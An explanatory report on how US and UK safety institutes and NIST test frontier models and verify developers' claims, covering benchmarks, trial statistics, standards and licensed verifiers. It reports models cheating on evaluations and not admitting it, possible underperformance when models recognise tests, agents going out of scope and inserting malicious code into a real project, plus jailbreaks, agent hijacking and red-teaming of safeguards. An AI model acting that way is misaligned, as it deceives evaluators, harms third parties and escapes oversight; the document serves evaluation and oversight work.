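The center's clearest published checks of developers' claims are in its work on DeepSeek and Z.ai, although these claims are more about general ability than safety. Both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so testing them doesn't require an agreement. The agreements still mattered for the GLM-5.2 report, because it compared the Chinese model with American models whose system-level safeguards were off.

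DeepSeek reported results for V4 Pro that were roughly level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on their questions. CAISI had chosen the benchmarks before seeing the results, and it concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

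To combine the benchmarks, the center borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question from the same set of answers. Here each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The center reports ability on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. These overall scores don't show how much the gap varies between tests. On one mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4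 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The report on GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, went further and set the company's claims beside the center's results. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with a capability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. It rejected the comparison with Opus, because GLM-5.2 had scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. These are some of its scores, in percent, with standard errors:

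| Benchmark | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench (translating software) | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |

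The 19-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on PortBench is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Memorization of public tests does not easily explain it either, because the gap is nearly as wide on ExploitBench, which is also public. The easier tests may no longer separate strong models, while long, practical tasks still do. Z.ai's claim also referred to standard benchmarks, which do not include PortBench. The center showed that the claim does not hold for a new kind of coding task, which matters more to a buyer than whether Z.ai reported its own tests correctly.

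The center also reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, mainly to check that it was running the model properly. Even if every number a company reports is accurate, the company can still mislead by choosing which tests to report.

The center had no developer claims to check when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, because Z.ai had published no safeguard results. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack on software step by step without an openly malicious framing. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, the center ran the American models with their classifiers on and the Chinese models without any, since that is how someone who downloads an open-weight model would normally run it. Z.ai's own online service might block more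 requests. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so the center calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

In an earlier report, from September 2025, the center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, an attack called agent hijacking. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

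Such a political message is a reason to look closely at the choice of tests, though the later reports are somewhat reassuring. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did little to support the secretary's argument. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models in hacking skill (AISI). CAISI's page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news in November.

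### Attacking safeguards with the developer's help

In 2025 US CAISI and UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic with far more access than a customer has. OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic provided versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected and showed testers the live scores of its classifiers. This access let the testers develop an attack on a weakly protected version and then adapt it to stronger ones, as Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains.

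The testers found weaknesses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in a collaboration that began in May and ran through the release of GPT-5 in August. US CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). One finding at Anthropic led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than just patch the one vulnerability.

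This testing is probably the most useful visible result of the agreements. It produced findings that the developers used to improve their products, but it did not verify any published safety claim. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. However, the detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to them. These accounts omit the number of failed attacks, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

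UK AISI had privileged access, and some of the flaws it found would be much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. An attacker who searched for them for long would probably have been banned. The practical danger may therefore be smaller than these flaws suggest. But a failed search by testers with this much help is much better evidence of safety than one by outsiders.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

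UK AISI has published more about the strongest American models than CAISI has. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, on hacking exercises including capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

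The harder exercise was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the attacker has to combine many steps. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

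A month later the institute reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier checkpoint had never finished, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026)). Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, they were relying on tests of the earlier version. Selected partners had received the stronger one. Because a test report is evidence about the version tested, readers need to know whether that version is the one in use.

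UK AISI tested Mythos on the institute's own exercises rather than checking a specific statement by Anthropic. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, describes the institute's task as finding out whether Mythos was a meaningful step change in hacking ability. The institute was well placed to judge because it had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. It found a clear step up, which supports the broader claim that the model was unusually capable.

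AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it network access. The results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company, because the ranges had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with network access and explicit instructions to attack. Scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

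The institute's shorter tasks are barely informative now. Only six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos checkpoint solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The model has reached the limit of the suite, so AISI can't tell how much further it could go. AISI is building new ranges with active defenses.

### What a small number of trials can show

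Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and from about 26% to 88% for six in ten, so the two overlap heavily. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The result on "The Last Ones" is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", which is stronger evidence.

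How much the width of the interval matters depends on the claim. If a developer said that its model could not take over such a network, a single genuine success would refute it, however wide the interval. If the developer said that the model succeeds less than half the time, neither result would settle the question.

Claims about safeguards usually need the opposite calculation, because the tester hopes to see no failures at all. Suppose that a tester tries n times to get a dangerous answer and the safeguard holds every time. If the safeguard's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

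p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/n unless n is small.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If a safeguard doesn't fail in 300 trials, that supports the claim that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not the broader claim that it works. If hostile users make 10,000 attempts, a failure rate just under 1% still allows almost 100 dangerous answers. To support a bound ten times lower, a tester needs ten times as many trials without a failure, which is feasible for automated questions but very expensive when experts spend hours on each attempt.

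The same calculation applies to GLM-5.2, which refused none of ten attack-building tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of such requests, the model's true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%. Opus 4.6 completed "The Last Ones" in none of its ten attempts, so its true success rate could also be as high as 26%, which is well within the interval for the first Mythos checkpoint.

All ten attempts also took place on the same simulated network. They show how much a model's results vary by chance on that network, but even 100 more attempts there would not show how it would do on another one. Evaluators therefore need to justify, in each case, the calculation's assumption that attempts are independent. In its report AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results.

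### Hostile users

The bound of 3/n assumes that the tests and future attempts are random samples from the same population, but a hostile user doesn't choose prompts at random. If 299 prompts fail and one works, the user reuses the one that works and perhaps posts it online. The share of later attempts that succeed can then jump from below 1% to nearly 100%, although neither the model nor the safeguard has changed.

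Security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt, according to NIST's slides. CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 illustrate the problem. The center first tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. It then used a program that generates attacks, keeps the better ones and improves them over many rounds. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist this adaptive attacker for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models (CAISI).

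A better report would say how much effort an attack took as well as how often it worked. It would include how many attempts a skilled team needed before its first success, what access the team had, and whether it could reuse the method on other requests. Two safeguards may have the same failure rate on a fixed list of prompts even if one takes 20 minutes to break and the other takes 500 hours.

### Models that recognize tests or cheat on them

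The calculation can also be unreliable if the model can tell a test from real use. Test networks often have odd names, empty mailboxes or tasks that are too tidy. If a model recognizes these signs and behaves more cautiously, 300 clean trials limit its failure rate only in situations that it takes for tests. More trials of the same kind would lower that limit but still not extend it to real use. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model that recognizes the test could perform below its real ability and appear safer than it is. Testers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with logs from actual use, but most of those logs belong to the developer.

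Cheating usually inflates a model's capability score. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, two researchers at the center, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester has implemented it. They searched old transcripts and found models that had looked up the answers online or satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. On an internal test of software attacks, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success that models had achieved by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On two other benchmarks, the share was 0.3% or less for each kind of cheating. These are minimum figures, since the search can't have caught everything.

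The definition does not depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule. Finding a solution on the internet may be sensible for an assistant at work, but in a test it ruins the measurement and makes comparisons unfair to models that solve the task as the tester intended. NIST's longer account, *Background*, cites an experiment in which the testing company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, and the models' performance fell by about 15%.

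UK AISI has found much higher rates of attempted cheating in its cyber evaluations. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8% (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*). These rates include attempts that failed or that the testers caught, while Hamin and Edelman counted only successful cheating, so the figures are not comparable. CyberScoop reported that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when the institute asked, so a tester who relied on a model's own account would miss much of it.

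AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. This is a sensible precaution, but human reviewers can't be sure they have caught every case of cheating, and their work grows with the number and length of the runs.

In the summer of 2026, the institute failed to contain agents it was testing. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute had given them open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do (AISI's *Incident Report* (2026)). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*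 (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a review of 122 runs with seven models found 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

This too was a separate finding, made by accident, about how these models behave with few restrictions. The institute can't use it to estimate a failure rate for the commercial products, which run with more safeguards. The 19 actions also occurred in only ten of the runs, so an agent that had left its assigned task once often did so again. Counting them as 19 independent events would overstate how much the institute had learned about the chance that an agent leaves its task in the first place.

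## How test methods become standards

Agreed methods would make results from different testers comparable. UK AISI's and CAISI's figures on cheating were not. A published standard would also give assessors a written requirement to check a developer's claims against. NIST has been trying since March 2025 to speed up the writing of such standards for AI. By November 2026 it had issued several drafts and guidance documents, but none had become a published standard for testing frontier models.

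### From a definition to a certificate

Take Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than two earlier models. Before an outside assessor could certify a claim of this kind, several groups would have to answer these questions:

| Stage | Question to settle | Who usually settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared definition | What counts as an attempt to get around a limit? | Researchers, often in a consortium |
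| Test protocol | Which tasks, how many runs, what permissions, and who reads the logs? | A laboratory that has tried the test |
| Guidance | When does this protocol suit a claim, and how should testers report the result? | NIST, after public comment |
| Zero draft | Which parts of the guidance can become requirements? | NIST, with outside contributors |
| Committee draft | Do developers, customers, testers and others accept the wording? | A private standards body |
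| Published standard | What is the final requirement? | The same standards body |
| Conformity assessment | Does this model or company meet the requirement? | The developer, a customer or an independent assessor |

Conformity assessment means showing, by testing, inspection or certification, that a product, process or organization meets a stated requirement. Many test methods are never used for this. Some remain useful as guidance, and others go out of date before a standards committee considers them.

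Police forces and border agencies exchange fingerprints and face images in a format defined by a US standard, and NIST wrote software that checks whether a system follows it. The standard runs to more than 600 pages and repeats requirements for the same data in different sections. A file format is far easier to specify than the safe behavior of an AI agent, but even this one caused problems. Biometric Update's *NIST introduces spec to make biometric data exchange format machine-readable* reports that users interpreted the repeated requirements differently, so NIST has now published a version that computers can read.

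### NIST's legal duties

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. These bodies are mostly private organizations in which interested parties agree on a text. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Act also makes NIST responsible for coordinating the standards and conformity assessment work of federal, state and local governments with that of the private sector, so that companies do not face needless or duplicate requirements.

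OMB Circular A-119, revised in 2016, tells agencies how to apply the Act. A voluntary consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process and hear appeals. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. The law gives preference to private standards, but agencies don't have to use impractical ones. The circular treats a standard as impractical if, among other things, it would be inadequate or ineffective for the agency's purpose. An agency that needed to test models for weapons knowledge could therefore write its own test if the private standard was too weak.

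These duties explain why NIST hands its drafts to private committees, but they don't let NIST require anyone to follow the result. Its guidance becomes binding only when a law, regulation or contract adopts it. For example, federal contractors have to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, under the government's purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A federal agency could similarly require a developer to submit a test report in a standard form before the agency buys access to a model, though this would reach only developers that want the contract.

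### The zero draft on testing

NIST is trying to shorten the work of private standards committees by writing "zero drafts." It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. It then submits a nearly complete text to a standards body, whose members can still change it. NIST says AI standards need to be written quickly and with input from people who do not usually take part in writing standards, which is hard to do together.

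The pilot covers two of the four topics that NIST first offered. One is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Here, verification has the narrow engineering meaning of checking that a system meets its design requirements, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use.

NIST published a detailed outline of the TEVV draft in July 2025, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended NIST's efforts in comments that September. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a 2026 slide deck by Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group for AI standards and guidelines, reports that NIST was turning its outlines and the feedback into concrete text. It lists the NIST consortium among the sources of input. When NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, TEVV was still at the outline stage, sixteen months after the pilot began. The consortium's task group on the draft was due to start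 work in August.

The other topic, public documentation of models and datasets, is further along. NIST released a full draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The next revision may be the last before submission. The draft lists fields that documentation should or could include. If a standards body made some of them mandatory, an assessor could quickly check whether a system card contained them, though not whether the entries were true.

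A bigger limitation of the TEVV draft is that NIST plans a general framework built on "organization-defined requirements and objectives" and does not intend to focus on specific test methods. Two developers could therefore set very different requirements for themselves and both conform. An assessor could use such a standard to check a process claim, such as whether a developer set a goal for its biological tests, justified its choice of method and recorded the method's limits. The assessor couldn't use it to decide whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

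### The face recognition precedent

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, and its experience shows that a government laboratory can evaluate vendors' products using a precise protocol and data the vendors have never seen. Since 2017 vendors have been able to submit new software on a continuing basis. They send NIST a compiled program, which it runs on its own computers with photographs from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police files. NIST limits how often each vendor can submit, which makes it harder to tune a program to the hidden photographs by trial and error. It publishes the results under the vendors' names.

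For each pair of photographs, the program calculates a similarity score *s* and declares a match if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. This can go wrong in two ways:

- The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people for which *s* ≥ *t*.
- The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person for which *s* < *t*.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the program to miss more true ones. A vendor could therefore advertise a low rate for one kind of error and leave out the other. NIST prevents this by setting each program's threshold to produce the same false match rate, such as one in 100,000, and then comparing how many true matches the programs miss.

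In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. A vendor's overall accuracy figure could be correct and still hide a much higher error rate for some groups. After the report, buyers could ask about a specific vendor's results.

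Much of this procedure would work for general-purpose models. A laboratory can withhold its test questions, give every model the same tools and publish results by name. Fixing one error rate would also make claims about safeguards more informative, because filters also err in two ways, by letting dangerous requests through and by blocking harmless ones. A standard could require testers to set each filter so that it wrongly blocks, say, one in 1,000 ordinary science questions, and then compare how many dangerous requests get past each one.

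Face recognition is easier to test, though. NIST knows whether two photographs show the same person, whereas experts disagree about whether a model's plan for making a chemical would work. Face recognition programs also have a narrow, fixed task. An AI model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and the time it gets, and a tester who handles these badly will underestimate the model's abilities.

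A vendor can give NIST a compiled face recognition program at little risk, but a frontier developer is very unlikely to hand over the weights of its best model. If NIST instead sends its questions to the developer's computers, the questions may not stay secret. The sealed-processor trials with Google DeepMind are an attempt to solve this problem, but so far only for a small model. Even in the face recognition tests, a vendor can submit a program that differs from the one it sells.

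### A new testbed with withheld data

On 27 July 2026 NIST announced a broader program with a similar design, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Organizations can volunteer models or test data, and the models run on data that NIST withholds from their developers. According to Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026), the program has four phases. It starts with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST is accepting very few other tests or models while it works out how to collaborate with outside partners.

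The program can check claims about how accurately a model reads particular kinds of images, but none of its first tasks concerns a dangerous capability. NIST could later add a safety test under the existing procedure if it found suitable data and developers agreed to enter.

Because entry is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. This is less of a problem in face recognition, where government customers look at NIST's results and a vendor without any is at a disadvantage. Frontier developers do not yet face comparable pressure from buyers to enter the new program.

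### DualChem

In autumn 2026 the AI testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had built with CAISI (by then CAISSI). The government chose the subject. The benchmark has 600 questions, reviewed by experts with doctorates, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Many of the questions have both legitimate and dangerous uses, so a model can't judge them just by looking for openly malicious wording.

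Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale produced these figures itself, and Meta bought nearly half of Scale in 2025, so readers of a ranking that includes Meta's models would want to know who else had checked the scores.

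What the 67% means depends on the claim. NIST's AI 800-3 separates benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, expected performance on a larger population of similar questions, as Jamison explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Suppose that a model answers each DualChem question once and that the questions are a random sample of such a population. The standard error of its generalized accuracy is then

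√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019,

which gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 71%. Running the same questions a hundred times would make the benchmark accuracy almost exact. It would do much less for generalized accuracy, because the model might do better or worse on questions that Scale didn't write.

DualChem can check a claim about a model's chemical knowledge, but it can't measure how much the model helps a novice, which Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, described as one of the project's aims. Measuring that requires comparing people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark across 12 disciplines, criticizes existing tests of scientific danger for measuring factual recall instead of realistic misuse. DualChem's ambiguous questions may address part of this criticism, but an accurate answer about one synthesis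 step is far from enough to produce a working weapon. A model that gets a third of its answers wrong could also badly mislead a novice.

The benchmark is also relevant to claims about safeguards. FedScoop reports that models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous. Chemists have good reasons to ask such questions, so answering them is not in itself a failure. More worryingly, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. This kind of test could refute a developer's claim that its model weighs risk against benefit.

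Scale has held back the data so that models can't train on it. This means outsiders can't judge the quality of the questions themselves and must rely on Scale and the government. Testing through ordinary commercial accounts would also expose the questions to developers, so NIST would need either strict terms on data retention or a regular supply of new questions.

### Measuring how much a model helps

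Uplift, the gain in people's performance from a model's help, is central to capability claims such as Anthropic's CB-1, but it is hard to measure. With *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, NIST opened a draft on measuring it, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February.

In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the model and others to work without it. If the success rates are *p*₁ with the model and *p*₀ without it, the estimated uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. With *n* people in each group, its standard error is

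√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) / *n*].

Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but the approximate 95% interval runs from 5 to 35. The data would be consistent with both a developer's claim that the help is modest and a critic's claim that it is serious. To narrow the interval to plus or minus 5 points, the researchers would need about 460 people in each group. Few laboratories can find that many suitable volunteers for a task that takes days.

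The comparison group's tools matter just as much. They might be a textbook, a search engine or last year's model. If they include a good older model, the measured uplift will be smaller, although the new model is no less dangerous. Two developers could then both claim "no significant uplift" and mean different things. A standard would have to fix the comparison group's tools, the participants' skills, the time limit and the rule for scoring partial success.

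Researchers have already done some of the preparatory work for standards. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) examines the methodological problems of these trials and possible solutions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They are worded as requirements, with reasons and instructions, so a committee could adapt them fairly easily. NIST's draft gives government testers, developers and their critics a common text to debate, though it is not yet a standard.

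### Practices for agents that leave their task

Ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents offer the most direct help with containment claims. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST published them with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 16 October 2026. Executive Gov reported that members of the consortium's Task Group 8 gave feedback.

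The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant action that breaches the limits its operator set. The National Law Review notes that if an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed and do not count them as the main cause of a control incident. A developer could therefore truthfully report no control incidents in a month when attackers had hijacked several of its agents. Anyone checking a containment claim would have to ask about both control incidents and hijackings.

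Several practices would produce evidence that an assessor could use. Operators should keep time-stamped logs that are hard to alter and complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did, including tool calls that the system rejected. An assessor could choose 20 runs at random, try to reconstruct them from the logs and count the failures. Operators should also ensure that agents can't interfere with the monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports recommendations that operators bring in independent auditors to assess their controls and limit network access to an approved list. UK AISI's tests in the summer of 2026 would not have met the network access recommendation, because agents had open internet access.

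The practices are less helpful to people whose systems an agent reaches. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive of the security company Mitiga complains that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which deployed agents act. Records held by the affected organization are valuable because the agent doesn't write them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the point is sound.

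NIST plans further guidance on incidents and is considering a two-part update of its general incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended harm (MeriTalk). Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the October practices to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits even while they are voluntary. A developer that ignored them might then have to explain why in court.

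### Standards take years and models change in months

Critics of the standards route are right that standards take a long time to write. International standards often take about three years, and the TEVV draft hadn't reached a private committee after sixteen months. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a standard that named particular models or test questions would be obsolete long before publication. A law that depends on unwritten standards, as the EU's AI Act partly does, may have to wait for them.

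The parts of a test do not all age at the same speed. The difference between a false match and a missed match has hardly changed in decades, though NIST has replaced both the images and the algorithms. In AI testing, the slower-changing parts include:

- definitions, such as what makes an action uninstructed
- rules for sampling, repeating runs and stating uncertainty
- the records that a developer keeps and for how long
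- the facts that every report must contain, including the model version and active safeguards

A standard could specify these and leave the questions, attacks and time limits to a testing body that updates them every few months. Guidance can also be published much faster than a standard. The October practices came out five months after NIST's workshop on incidents, partly because no committee had to reach consensus on them.

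This answer works better for some tests than for others. In its draft AI 800-2, NIST advises that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time (Smith, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, 2026). They are less suitable when conditions change or people take part. As agents' tasks get longer, they often change in form as well as difficulty, so a protocol for a two-hour task may not work for one that takes a week. Even a testing body that works quickly will sometimes have no good test for a new capability. It should then report the capability as "not assessed". A standard should allow that result, and developers should not be able to present it as a pass.

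### Certifying paperwork

A vague standard can make a company look safer than it is. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an outside auditor had certified it to this standard. Starting that May, the company's biological-weapons classifiers were off for eleven months on its human-feedback platforms. This did not make the certificate false, because an auditor can examine a management system without testing whether a filter is running on every route to the model.

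A better standard would require evidence of the result. For example, it could require a developer to send a harmless test request that the classifier should always block through every route to its models each week, and keep the results. An assessor could then pick routes without warning and repeat the check. This would probably have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms within days, if the developer had a complete list of routes. The assessor would need to check that list against network records and contracts.

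Only some requirements are easy to sharpen in this way. The October practices call for telling the public about incidents, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". According to TechRadar, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a delay that long qualifies, and a fixed deadline would remove the disagreement. No similar change would settle what counts as "significant" help with a weapon, because experts disagree about how to measure such help and how much of it matters.

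Process requirements still have some value where no reliable test exists. An assessor can confirm that a company planned a trial before seeing the results, reported every expert's score and did not change its threshold afterwards. These checks would make Anthropic's CB-2 verdict easier to judge, though they could not show that it was right. A certificate based on them should state that it covers the conduct of the trial and not the safety of the model.

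## Licensing private organizations to verify developers

A written requirement has little effect unless someone competent checks whether developers meet it. A government can have private organizations do this by setting qualifications, licensing the organizations that meet them, and revoking the licenses of those that do poor work. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the largest AI developers would have to hire one. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

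Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets," in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete over how best to meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made the proposal with Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that the bill would regulate.

### Who would get a license

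A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue and revoke the licenses and would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules. Neither NIST nor its testing center has a role in licensing under the July text, although King notes that an earlier draft included the center in the system.

An applicant has to submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use
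- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change
- the technical qualifications of its staff
- any subcontractors and their qualifications

The Under Secretary may grant a license only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and can set up expert panels to advise on particular risks. The bill sets no minimum number of staff, years of experience or security clearances, so the assessment of an applicant could depend on rules that have not been written.

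An applicant also has to demonstrate independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", a broader test than independence from one client. The rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Most organizations that know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers, so a strict reading of the independence test could exclude the best-qualified applicants. Under a loose reading, a firm could get a license even if it assesses one developer while selling services to that developer's rivals.

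### What the IVO would judge

The IVO would assess whether a developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

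Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $300 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the mitigation is acceptable on a simple expected-value reading. If the chance is 4%, the expected harm is $400 billion and the mitigation fails. None of the tests described so far can distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance for an event that has never happened.

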